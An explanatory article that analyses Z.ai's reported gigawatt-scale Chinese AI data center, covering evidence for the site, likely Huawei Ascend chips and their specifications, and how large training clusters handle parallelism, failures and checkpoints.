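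If the site held five clusters, each would need about 133,000 chips to bring the total to a gigawatt of IT power, making each cluster larger than everything Huawei was running at Horinger. Z.ai could instead fill the site with 66 clusters of 10,000 chips, but "several" would be an odd word for that many.

The largest deployment Z.ai has described used roughly 100,000 Chinese chips to serve a model in August. Z.ai had already confirmed to Yicai that it was serving models at that scale, according to 东方财富网. If the chips use as much power as Horinger's, they would draw about 150 megawatts and provide 72,000 H100e, slightly less than Horinger. If they were all at the gigawatt site, it would have been at least 15% full by the end of August, and fuller if Z.ai also had training clusters there.

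### Whether outsiders have found the site

Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and examined several of the largest candidates in depth. They found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: the data center company VNET's site at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, and Huawei's campus at Wuhu. After the November revision, Wuhu exceeds Horinger only in power.

Neither site appears to be Z.ai's. Epoch AI's best guess is that the chips at the VNET site belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Epoch estimates that the chips at Wuhu include about 84,000 Nvidia H20s, whereas Z.ai's site is supposed to have only Chinese chips.

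The five largest sites in Epoch AI's directory also include none from Z.ai, and all five are in the United States. Epoch AI cautions in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that its coverage is not comprehensive, and estimates that its database covers only 46% of the world's AI computing. It could easily have missed a campus with a few working buildings. A full gigawatt would be harder to miss because it would take about 14 buildings like the ones at Horinger, with dense cooling on every roof. The search results are therefore better evidence that the site was far from full than that it did not exist.

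*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, counts more than 1,000 data centers in China with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, including many that do ordinary computing. Z.ai's gigawatt would be about 4% of that capacity. The report examines the sites of ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei individually, but not Z.ai's. SemiAnalysis also sells a database that identifies the tenant of each building, so its clients may know more than the public does.

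Construction times make it more likely that a landlord or partner built the site and Z.ai moved in later. Everlyn and colleagues write that Chinese builders routinely complete 100-megawatt data centers in under 12 months. Even if builders put up ten of those side by side at that speed, a gigawatt site finished in July 2026 would probably have been under construction by the second half of 2025. Epoch AI found that buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of the shell to full operation, which would put the start in 2024. Either way, work probably began when Z.ai had much less money, before its stock market listing in January 2026. Everlyn and colleagues also report high vacancy rates in Chinese data centers, so Z.ai may have had empty buildings to choose from.

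DeepSeek's plans for a site of similar size have been easier to trace. Huxiu's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026) describes media reports from late July that the company planned to add about a gigawatt in Ulanqab, partly by building and partly by leasing, with the first computing capacity due between late 2027 and early 2028. DeepSeek did not comment, but it had advertised in April for a data center delivery manager and an operations engineer in Ulanqab, and the city government's website had repeatedly mentioned the company's presence there. Similar job advertisements from Z.ai could narrow the search to one city, where analysts could look for a campus with enough cooling.

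Outsiders could follow Colossus 2 closely while it was being built. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) traced the project to the purchase of a Memphis warehouse in March 2025. By August they could count 119 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which was renting out the gas turbines, had disclosed orders that included about 1,140 megawatts for Elon Musk's firm. SpaceX later published the number of chips and their power in the filing for its stock market listing, and Epoch AI's estimates from the cooling and the turbines broadly agreed with those figures.

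The most useful evidence for Z.ai's site would be a satellite image showing a substation and cooling equipment large enough for a gigawatt. In China the substation is often inside a plain rectangular building, but the cables coming out of it are visible. A series of images could also show how much of the site was running, and snow can help in winter. When Epoch AI saw snow in the fan openings of some chillers at Alibaba's Zhangbei data center, it concluded that they were idle, because warm air from a running chiller would have melted the snow.

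Records from the local grid company could confirm the size of the power connection and perhaps the load. Even a full site would draw less power than its capacity, since Epoch AI finds that data centers typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average.

A lease could link the site to Z.ai, which an image can't. VNET and GDS, the two Chinese data center landlords listed in the United States, signed 1.3 gigawatts of large leases in the first half of 2026, according to Everlyn and colleagues. A one-gigawatt lease to Z.ai would have been most of that total, and it would have been hard to leave out of their announcements. But several of China's largest landlords are not listed, and a lease with one of them might not become public. In that case, Z.ai's accounts for 2026, due in spring 2027, could be the best source, because a Hong Kong-listed company has to report large lease liabilities and commitments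 to buy equipment.

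## Which Chinese chips could be inside

Bloomberg's source said the chips were Chinese but did not name the supplier, so it is partly a guess that the site is a larger version of Huawei's Horinger campus. The Next Web mentions Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba as leading Chinese chip designers but does not link any of them to the site. Z.ai's disclosures about its models and reporting on its other clusters provide better evidence.

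### The case for Huawei

Z.ai already uses Huawei's chips. It said it had trained GLM-5.2 only on Ascend processors, according to Digital Today, and Tom's Hardware bases its inference about the data center's supplier on that model. Verdict reports that Z.ai also planned to fine-tune GLM models on Ascend hardware with CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, the software for running AI models on Nvidia chips. A developer with a working training system has good reason to buy more of the same chips, because switching makers means rewriting and retesting a lot of code.

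The size of the site also makes Huawei the more likely supplier. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while Cunningham puts Cambricon's shipments that year at about 142,000. If Cambricon's chips need as much power as the ones at Horinger, a year's shipments would use only about a fifth of a gigawatt. Huawei is therefore probably the only company that could fill most of the site, but the part running in July may have been small enough for another company to supply.

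### Other possible suppliers

Z.ai has adapted its models to many other chips. *GLM-5* (2026), its technical report on the model it released in February, lists seven Chinese platforms: Huawei Ascend, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. Z.ai says it optimized everything from kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a chip, to the frameworks that handle users' requests.

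Z.ai could therefore use any of the seven, but it may not have bought them all. Customers can run its open-weight models on their own hardware, so Z.ai has a commercial reason to support chips it doesn't own. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is not one of the seven, so it seems a less likely supplier.

The most specific report about Z.ai's suppliers concerns the cluster of roughly 100,000 chips that was serving GLM-5.3-Flash in August. *智谱推出对标DeepSeek的轻量旗舰模型，由10万国产卡支持*, from the Chinese business news outlet LatePost, says the chips may come from Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon. Z.ai did not comment. *10万张国产卡支持海外最火模型“牛来*, a STAR Market Daily item on TMTPost published later that morning, gives the same three names without a source and may well be repeating LatePost. All About Industries writes that analysts suspect a mix of Ascend and other Chinese chips.

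Z.ai's technical document on the cluster doesn't identify the chips but describes some of their limitations. 龙 reports in *智谱新模型“牛来”跑在10万国产卡上，SemiAnalaysis评价“英伟达护城河再受考验* that a single chip's main bottlenecks were the capacity and speed of its memory. Z.ai compressed the model's parameters and intermediate results to 8 bits each, and stored data about users' conversations in a mixture of INT8 (8-bit integers), FP8 (8-bit floating-point numbers) and a 16-bit format.

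The INT8 part would suit Huawei's 910C, which cannot do FP8 arithmetic. DeepSeek has had to convert its FP8 models to INT8 to run them on that chip, according to Cunningham. The FP8 part is only weak evidence that the cluster also had newer chips or another company's, because a chip can store numbers in one format and convert them to another before calculating.

Z.ai has not said how much memory its chips have, a detail that would help a lot in identifying them. When Meituan said the Chinese accelerators that trained its LongCat 2.0 model had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800, Cunningham could rule out the 910C and the whole 950 series, leaving the 64-gigabyte 910B or something similar.

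Z.ai's purchase of XCore Sigma, which makes software for chips from different vendors, is another hint that Z.ai uses several chip suppliers. That software would be less useful to a company that had only Ascend chips.

A site with several makes of chip would probably keep each make in its own cluster. Cunningham explains that chips from different vendors use different software, communication systems and number formats, so a company can't easily combine them for one tightly synchronized training job. There is little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several vendors' chips. Serving a model is easier to divide, because each cluster can run its own copy and answer different users. Bloomberg's source spoke of several clusters, and Z.ai could have bought Ascends for the training clusters and cheaper or more readily available chips for some of the others.

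| Maker | Has Z.ai said GLM-5 runs on its chips? | Named as a possible supplier of the 100,000-chip cluster? | Indication of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Yes | Yes | About 800,000 chips in 2025 |
| Moore Threads, Hygon | Yes | Yes | No figure |
| Cambricon | Yes | No | About 142,000 chips in 2025 |
| Kunlunxin, MetaX, Enflame | Yes | No | No figure |
| Alibaba's T-Head | Not on the list | No | 10,000 chips at Shaoguan |
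| Iluvatar CoreX | Not on the list | No | About 52,000 chips by mid-2025 |
| Biren | Not on the list | No | More than 10,000 chips deployed |

Huawei is the best guess for most of the chips at the gigawatt site, and a single supplier is the simplest explanation of the July report. Moore Threads and Hygon are the most likely additional suppliers. Z.ai may add others as it fills the rest of the building. One possibility is Iluvatar, which says its Tiangai 300 accelerator beats Nvidia's H200 on selected measures (DIGITIMES, *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power*, 2026).

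### Huawei's four chips

If the chips are Huawei's, they could be any of four models. The 910B, the oldest, made up most of Huawei's output in 2024. The 910C puts two logic dies of the same type in one package, which doubles both the computing power and the memory. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecast that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, about 653,000 of them 910Cs.

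The 950PR and 950DT are the 2026 generation. They use the same pair of compute dies, so they have the same peak arithmetic speed, but their memory is very different.

Chips are faster with shorter numbers, and companies like to advertise the highest figure, so a fair comparison with Nvidia's chips has to use the same number format. At 8 bits, the 950 is half as fast as an H100. The 950's 4-bit speed is 2 petaflops, almost exactly the H100's 8-bit speed, so comparing those two figures would make the chips look equally fast.

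| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 64 GB HBM | about 1.6 TB/s | about 0.7 petaflops | None | By 2024 |
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB HBM | 3.2 TB/s | about 1.5 petaflops | None | By 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB, probably not HBM | 1.6 TB/s | 1 petaflop | 2 petaflops | Early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB HBM | 4 TB/s | 1 petaflop | 2 petaflops | Late 2026 |
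| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB HBM | about 3.4 TB/s | 2 petaflops | None | 2022 |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB HBM | 8 TB/s | about 5 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops | 2025 |

The 8-bit speeds of the 910B and 910C are for integers, and the others are for floating-point numbers. An H100 is equally fast with either, so the column compares peak speeds fairly. But a developer whose model uses FP8 must convert it to INT8 to get the 910C's full speed, or run it in 16 bits at half the speed.

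The B300 is about five times as fast as a 950 at 8 bits and almost seven times as fast at 4 bits. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) notes that even the H100 first shipped in 2022, and concludes that Huawei's chips are about four years behind.

The gap is narrower in memory, and narrower still after adjusting for price. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

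At one byte per parameter, storing GLM-5.3 in memory would take twelve 910Bs, six of any of the other three Ascends, or three B300s. Epoch AI also expects a 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT with Chinese HBM, and the model would need eight of those. These setups would have little memory left for the data about users' conversations, so a real system would need more chips.

### Slow memory for prompts, fast memory for answers

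Huawei probably gave the 950PR slower memory because it couldn't get enough HBM. At the start of 2026, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was producing too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips, but it was producing plenty of LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory common in phones. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something similar to LPDDR. A purported image of the chip supports this, because what look like the memory modules are too far from the compute dies to be HBM. CXMT may also have designed a custom memory for Huawei.

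How much a chip suffers from slow memory depends on how often it can reuse each parameter that it reads. If a chip processes many tokens together, it can read a parameter once and use it for all of them. With two operations per parameter for each token, and parameters of one byte each, the number of tokens needed to keep the arithmetic units busy is roughly:

tokens at once = operations per second ÷ (2 × bytes read per second)

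For a 950PR at 8 bits, this is 10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 1.6 × 10¹²), or about 310 tokens. For a 950DT it is 125. The numbers are much larger for a mixture-of-experts model because it uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. GLM-5 uses about 40 billion of its 744 billion, which raises the requirement to roughly 5,800 tokens on 950PRs and 2,300 on 950DTs.

During prefill, the chips can process a prompt's tokens in parallel. A programmer who asks the model about a large codebase may send tens of thousands of tokens in a single prompt, which would be enough to keep the 950PR's arithmetic units busy despite the chip's slow memory.

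During decode, the chips process only one new token per conversation at a time. The 950PRs holding a copy of GLM-5 would have to generate answers for about 5,800 conversations at once to use their full computing capacity. They would still have to read each conversation's stored data separately, and adding users doesn't reduce that work. The 950DT is better at decode because it reads both the parameters and the conversation data two and a half times as fast.

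The 950PR's memory is about as fast relative to its arithmetic as that of the B300, a very good chip for generating answers. By the same formula, the B300 also needs about 310 tokens at once. But the B300 reads its memory five times as fast, so matching its bandwidth would take five 950PRs.

Using both versions of the 950 would let Z.ai reserve the scarce HBM for the work that needs it most. The 950PRs could process the prompts (prefill) and pass the resulting data to the 950DTs, which would write the answers (decode). Z.ai's serving software could probably handle this, since 龙 reports that it already runs the two steps on separate groups of chips.

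Z.ai would want fast memory for training too. Cunningham writes that modern reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating possible answers, which is decode work. All the improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 came from post-training, so Z.ai could use many 950DTs for training work that is much like serving.

Some analysts did not expect Huawei to use slower memory. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that LPDDR, as a general replacement for HBM, was not suitable for leading language models with modern reinforcement learning or for large-scale serving. Huawei has limited the disadvantage by using the chip for a narrower range of tasks.

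### Why the newer chip scores lower

Based on Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger, a 910C counts as about 0.74 H100e and a 950 as only about 0.5, mainly because Huawei used less silicon in the 950. Both chips have two logic dies, each about 665 square millimetres in the 910C and about 400 in the 950. The 950 does slightly more 8-bit arithmetic per square millimetre, but not enough to offset the 40% smaller area.

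Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies because of yield, the share of dies that work. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, whose process is less mature. Tiny defects appear more or less at random across a silicon wafer, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. A simple model of this is:

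yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Suppose wafers average 0.2 defects per square centimetre, an illustrative figure rather than SMIC's actual rate. About 26% of the 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 45% of the 400-square-millimetre ones. The smaller dies would therefore yield about 70% more usable silicon per wafer, so Huawei would get more computing from each wafer even though each chip is less powerful.

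The 950 also has advantages that the H100e measure leaves out. It can do arithmetic in FP8, which DeepSeek uses to train its models. It can also run models in 4-bit formats at 2 petaflops, about a third faster than the 910C's best speed. The 950DT has 25% more bandwidth than the 910C.

Energy efficiency may be the 950DT's most important advantage for a site with a fixed power supply. Cunningham estimates that it uses about as much energy per generated token as Nvidia's GB300, a version of the B300 for large rack systems. Each GB300 generates about three times as many tokens per second, so Z.ai would need more chips and more space to match it. But a gigawatt of 950DTs could generate about as many tokens as a gigawatt of GB300s. This estimate comes from a model of the hardware, not from measurements at a working data center. Cunningham thinks the 910C may still be slightly faster for some 16-bit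 work.

### What could have been running in July

The part of the site that was running in July could not have used Huawei's 950DT, which the company planned to release in the fourth quarter of 2026. Epoch AI expected mass production of the chip to begin in the second half of that year.

The data center could contain Huawei's 950PR, which was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. But if chips take four months to go into use, as Cottier and Bye assumed for Horinger, only the 950PRs that Huawei sold before about 20 March would have been running when the July report appeared. Huawei was also selling to other customers, and DeepSeek's founder specifically mentioned the 950 series when discussing his company's allocation.

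If Huawei was the supplier, the chips running in July were probably mostly 910Cs, perhaps with some older 910Bs and early 950PRs. Z.ai would also have had good reason to start with 910Cs, because they were plentiful in 2025 and their fast memory makes them usable for both prefill and decode.

The rest of the site will probably have newer chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stock of foreign parts for the 910C in 2026, so it may have few 910Cs left to sell after that. Chips that Z.ai installs in 2027 or later could be 950DTs or their successors. Somala and Bye report that Huawei brought its plans forward in September 2026 and aims to increase performance sevenfold over two generations. If Huawei succeeds, a site that fills slowly could end up with much more computing power than a gigawatt of 910Cs.

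### How Chinese the chips are

Tom's Hardware describes the site's chips as "domestically made". If they are 910Cs, the brand and design are Chinese, but the most valuable parts probably aren't. Epoch AI cites a teardown of a 910C that found logic dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix.

The sample was probably typical. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. A 910B needs one die and a 910C needs two, so by their figures, the chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 needed about 2 to 2.3 million dies. Huawei could have built all of them with TSMC dies, but it also used some from SMIC, so a 910C may contain logic dies made in China.

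A 910C is less likely to contain Chinese memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had acquired 13 million stacks of foreign HBM by September 2025, mostly from Samsung, which is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. CXMT had not yet shipped much HBM. Epoch AI expects Huawei to build the remaining 910Cs in 2026 with stockpiled Samsung memory and HBM smuggled in during 2025. Much of the Samsung stock is an older type that doesn't fit the 950DT.

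The equipment around the accelerators may also be partly foreign. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei used shell companies to have TSMC make the general-purpose processors in its servers and the switches that link its Ascends. They infer this from supply-chain evidence, and it is less certain than the teardown findings.

The 950PR comes closest to being entirely Chinese. Its logic comes mainly from SMIC, and its memory probably comes from CXMT. But SMIC's factories depend on foreign machinery, including lithography scanners from the Dutch company ASML. The newer 950DT may be less Chinese. Epoch AI estimates that about a quarter of the 950DTs Huawei makes in 2026 will use smuggled HBM.

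## How 10,000 chips work as one cluster

A cluster of 10,000 chips trains a model less than 10,000 times as fast as one chip. All the chips have to work on the same parameters, so they keep stopping to exchange results, and the fast ones wait for the slow ones. The training speed of Z.ai's clusters therefore depends on their networks and reliability as well as their chips.

Huawei has published detailed accounts of two large training runs on its Ascend chips. One used 8,192 chips, close to the size Bloomberg's source gave for Z.ai's clusters.

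### One training step

Huawei's Pangu Team (2025), in *Pangu Ultra*, described how it trained a model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens. Pangu Ultra is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. The training consisted of more than a million repetitions of the same step:

1. The training software takes a batch of text and splits it among groups of chips. For most of the run, a batch was 2,048 passages of about 4,000 tokens each.
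2. In the forward pass, the chips run the text through the model, which predicts each next token, and calculate how wrong the predictions were.
3. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the model from its output to its input. They calculate a gradient for each parameter, a number that shows which way to change the parameter to reduce the error, and how strongly the error responds.
4. The groups exchange their gradients and average them, so that the result reflects the whole batch.
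5. The software uses the averages to update the parameters. The next step begins when every group has the new values.

The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and the backward pass takes about four. The total for a training run is therefore roughly:

operations = 6 × parameters in use × tokens

For Pangu Ultra, this comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁵.

A single chip could not hold the model during training. Besides the parameters, the chips have to store the gradients and the records that the software uses to make updates. In a common setup this takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 2.2 terabytes for Pangu Ultra, and each of Huawei's chips had 64 gigabytes. Developers therefore divide up the model as well as the text. They have four main ways of sharing the work, and usually combine several:

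- Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The groups need to exchange gradients only once per step.
- Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within each layer of the model among several chips. They have to combine their results in every layer, so they need very fast links.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a different block of layers, like stations on an assembly line. Each chip passes its results to the next one.
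- Expert parallelism, for mixture-of-experts models, puts different experts on different chips. The software sends each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs.

The Pangu Team used 8,192 chips to run 128 copies of its model. It divided each copy into eight pipeline stages and split the work of each stage across eight chips, a method called tensor parallelism. The eight chips in each machine had fast direct links to one another, so the team kept the tensor parallelism inside the machines. The pipeline results travelled between machines over slower links, which gave each chip 200 gigabits per second.

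### Where the chips wait

At the start of a step, the last chip in an eight-stage pipeline has nothing to do until the first seven stages have processed some text. At the end, the early stages run out of work first. Developers shorten the wait by dividing each copy's text into small pieces and feeding them in one after another. With *p* stages and *n* pieces, the idle share of the time is:

idle share = (*p* − 1) ÷ (*p* − 1 + *n*)

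Pangu Ultra's training split 2,048 passages among 128 copies, or 16 per copy. With eight stages, the idle share would have been 7 ÷ 23, or about 30%. The team reduced this by giving each chip six small blocks of layers from different parts of the model instead of one large block. Each passage spends less time at a stage, so the later chips can start sooner. This has the same effect as multiplying *n* by six, and it cut the idle share to 7 ÷ 103, or 6.8%.

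The chips may also wait while they average the gradients. Each chip held 1/64 of the model, or about 2.1 billion parameters, so its gradients took up 4.2 gigabytes at two bytes each. Common averaging methods send about twice that over each chip's link, which would take a third of a second at 25 gigabytes per second. If the chips were Ascend 910Bs working in 16 bits, the whole step would have taken about 4.6 seconds, so this wait would have been tolerable. On a network a tenth as fast, the averaging would have taken more than three seconds. Software can hide part of the delay by sending the gradients of some layers while the chips are still calculating others.

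Balancing the pipeline brought the cluster to about 43% utilization. The team raised this to 52%, partly by letting chips communicate and calculate at the same time.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), from the same team, describes a model with 718 billion parameters, close to the size of GLM-5. The first setup used about 4,000 chips and reached 18.9% utilization. After more tuning, a cluster of about 6,000 chips reached 30.0%. That cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, and each forward and backward pass took 17.2 seconds.

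Utilization is lower partly because some experts receive more tokens than others. The chips holding the busiest experts take longer, and the rest wait. Developers can limit how many tokens each expert receives and let the excess skip that layer. In the team's trial, this affected about 8% of tokens in the 718-billion-parameter model, and it made a smaller model noticeably worse. The team instead predicted which experts would be busy and moved them among the chips to even out the load.

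Sending tokens to experts in other machines also takes time. The team reduced traffic on the slow links between machines by first copying tokens from machine to machine, then sending them to their experts over the fast links inside each machine. The 30% figure is a better guide for Z.ai than the 52% figure because its recent GLM models are also mixtures of experts.

### Supernodes

A supernode connects hundreds or thousands of chips with the kind of fast links that join the eight chips in one machine. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks, with copper cables inside each rack and optical fibres between racks. According to Epoch AI, each chip can send 400 gigabytes per second, and all can do so at once without slowing one another down. That is 16 times the speed of the links between machines in the Pangu Ultra cluster. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*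 (2025) describes the hardware as "fully peer-to-peer", meaning the components connect as equals.

Data going to another supernode has to travel over a separate network. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 26 CloudMatrix supernodes, so developers try to keep tensor and expert parallelism inside each one. They can use the separate network for gradients and pipeline results, which need less bandwidth.

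Z.ai could have bought such supernodes by July. Huawei said in September that customers had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes with 910C chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each had 384 chips, they contained more than 384,000 in total.

Nvidia puts fewer but much more powerful chips on its fast network. Epoch AI compares the two companies' systems:

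| System | Chips on the fast network | Speed per chip, each way | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 400 GB/s | Shipping |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | 8,192 | 1,000 GB/s | Late 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 | 15,488 | 1,100 GB/s | Late 2027 |
| Nvidia NVL72, Blackwell | 72 | 900 GB/s | Shipping |
| Nvidia NVL576, Rubin Ultra | 576 | 1,800 GB/s | 2028 |

The speeds of the largest Huawei systems can't be compared directly with those of the other systems. The Atlas 950 has 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a block and eight blocks in the full system. Its speed of 1,000 gigabytes per second is the rate at which each chip can send data into the network. Data going to a distant chip passes through shared links, which may be congested. Epoch AI notes that Huawei doesn't publish the figures needed to tell how fast distant parts of the system can communicate.

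Accounts of Huawei's September 2026 conference in Shanghai give two sizes for the next system. *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD* (Jin, 2026) reported 15,488 chips in 220 racks, covering about 2,200 square metres. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) gave the same number of chips. But the Atlas 960E that Huawei (2026) announced has at most 4,096. These are probably two versions of the system, with the larger one due in late 2027. Neither could have been running at Z.ai's site in July.

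Large supernodes need optical links because copper cables can carry such fast signals only a few metres. But equipment at both ends has to convert electrical signals to light and back, which uses power and adds parts that can fail. Huawei says a 4,096-chip system would normally need 48,000 optical modules, or almost 12 per chip.

The Atlas 960E replaces them with 5,500 larger optical units. These sit within a few centimetres of the chips, according to Xinhua's *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (2026), so the electrical signals travel a shorter distance. Huawei says the change saves more than 550 kilowatts and doubles the time the system runs without a fault. That is about 134 watts saved per chip, almost a tenth of what each chip at Horinger uses. A site full of 910Cs would not have these benefits.

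### Failures and checkpoints

In a synchronized training job, one broken chip or cable can stop all the others. If faults are independent, the average time between interruptions is:

time between interruptions = average time between faults for one chip ÷ number of chips

Suppose each chip, together with its share of the servers and network, causes one interruption every 50,000 hours, or a little under six years. This rate is an assumption for illustration, not a measurement of Ascend chips. A cluster of 10,000 chips would then stop every five hours on average, and one of 100,000 would stop every 30 minutes. A month-long run on either cluster would almost certainly be interrupted.

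Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters and the other data needed to resume training. After a failure, the software replaces or isolates the faulty machine, loads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. Saving more often means repeating less work, but it also takes time. A rough rule for the best interval is:

work between checkpoints = √(2 × time to save × time between interruptions)

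If saving takes one minute and restarting takes ten, the two clusters would lose the following amounts of time:

| | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Running time between interruptions | 300 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Work between checkpoints | 24 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Time spent saving, per interruption | 12 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Work to repeat, per interruption | 12 minutes | 4–5 minutes |
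| Time to restart | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Share of all time lost | 11% | 45% |

The larger cluster would still do about six times as much work as the smaller one, though it has ten times as many chips. If restarting took two minutes instead of ten, the larger cluster would lose only about 31% of its time.

Some faults don't stop the job. A chip may occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting an error, and the gradient exchange then spreads the mistake to every copy of the model. Developers can catch some of these faults by making the calculations deterministic, so the same inputs always give exactly the same result. They can repeat a calculation and check whether the results match.

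Good software can keep downtime low on a large cluster. The food delivery company Meituan reported in its *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) that it trained a 560-billion-parameter model on more than 20 trillion tokens within 30 days. It used tens of thousands of accelerators, and the system was available for training 98.48% of the time. Huawei claims 99.8% availability for the Atlas 960E, but a job on 100,000 chips would need about 25 of those supernodes. If their outages were independent, all 25 would be working at once only about 95% of the time.

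### The largest known run on Chinese chips

LongCat 2.0, which Meituan released in June 2026, is the best evidence that a very large Chinese cluster can pre-train a model. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them for each token. Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, says that pre-training covered more than 35 trillion tokens, took "millions of accelerator-days", and never went wrong in a way that forced the company to restore an earlier version of the model. By the formula above, the run took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, matching Cunningham's estimate.

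The model card doesn't identify the chip or say how many were used. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* attributes the figure of more than 50,000 domestic accelerators to Meituan, but xyzlabs's *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* says Meituan's official material gives no total. The figure probably comes from Meituan's technical blog, because Tabbit's third-party summary of that blog, *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), includes it. The summary also says the training took more than a month.

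The blog also thanks the makers of HCCL, Huawei's communication software, which suggests that the chips were Ascends. Cunningham thought they might be 910Bs because of their small memory, but the size of Meituan's supernodes points to the 910C. i-SCOOP reports that each supernode contained up to 48 machines, which at eight chips per machine makes 384 chips, the same number as in a CloudMatrix. Meituan may have counted each of a 910C's two 64-gigabyte dies as an accelerator. In that case, the cluster would have had about 25,000 whole 910Cs.

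Meituan's account is plausible. Cunningham estimated that the run would take about 1.7 million accelerator-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips, which agrees with "more than a month". He assumed 30% utilization, based on Huawei's result with about 6,000 chips, and allowed for time lost to failures and communication. Meituan says that connecting chips in supernodes increased training speed by about 30%.

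Cunningham notes that Meituan did not publish the run's exact duration, utilization, failure rate or time spent on checkpoints and recovery. Without these figures, it is unclear how efficient the run was. Tabbit mentions a claim that failures fell by more than 70%, but that doesn't show how reliable the cluster was without the original rate.

The model card gives enough information to estimate a rough upper limit on efficiency. If "millions" means at least two million accelerator-days, and each accelerator was as fast as a 910B, the chips averaged no more than about 17% of their peak speed over the whole run, including downtime. The true figure could be somewhat higher because the formula leaves out some of the model's calculations. Even so, Meituan seems to have used a very large number of chips to make up for low efficiency.

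Pangu Ultra is also strong evidence, and Huawei described that run in much more detail. The run used only 8,192 chips and took about as many operations as LongCat 2.0's. At 52% utilization, that many 910Bs would have needed about 83 days, not counting interruptions. A single cluster of the size Bloomberg's source described can therefore pre-train a large model, though slowly. At Cunningham's estimated efficiency, a run like LongCat 2.0's would take 10,000 chips about 170 days.

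Both successes came from companies with large engineering teams, and one of those companies designed the chips. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

### How far behind Nvidia

Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 matches eight to ten Ascend chips, either 910Cs or 950DTs, in large training runs. The GB300's peak 8-bit speed is only five times the 950DT's, so the estimate implies that the GB300 turns a 1.6 to 2 times larger share of its peak speed into training progress.

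This ratio comes from a model, not from a test of both chips on the same job, and the uncertainty is large. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, may have needed slightly more than twice as many operations as LongCat 2.0. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 950DTs could complete such a run in about 49 days, but his range is 33 to 146 days. The same number of GB300s could theoretically do it in about five days.

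If one GB300 does the training work of eight to ten Ascends, a 10,000-chip Ascend cluster would match about 1,000 to 1,250 GB300s, or roughly 14 to 17 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

### Why several clusters are not one

Five clusters of 10,000 chips can do as much arithmetic as one cluster of 50,000, but they can't necessarily train a model five times as fast as one of them could. They also need fast connections to one another. For a model the size of GLM-5, the gradients take up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each. Sending them between two clusters at one terabit per second would take about 12 seconds. A forward and backward pass of Pangu Ultra MoE took only 17 seconds, so the chips could spend a lot of their time waiting. A connection ten times as fast, which is much easier to build on one campus than between cities, would cut the transfer to just over a second.

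Adding copies of the model also makes pipelines less efficient. If Huawei had used four clusters like Pangu Ultra's and kept the batch at 2,048 passages, each of the 512 copies would have had only four passages, and the idle share would have risen from 6.8% to about 23%. The team could have used a larger batch, but beyond a certain size, larger batches improve the model less per token. Four clusters would also have four times as many interruptions as one.

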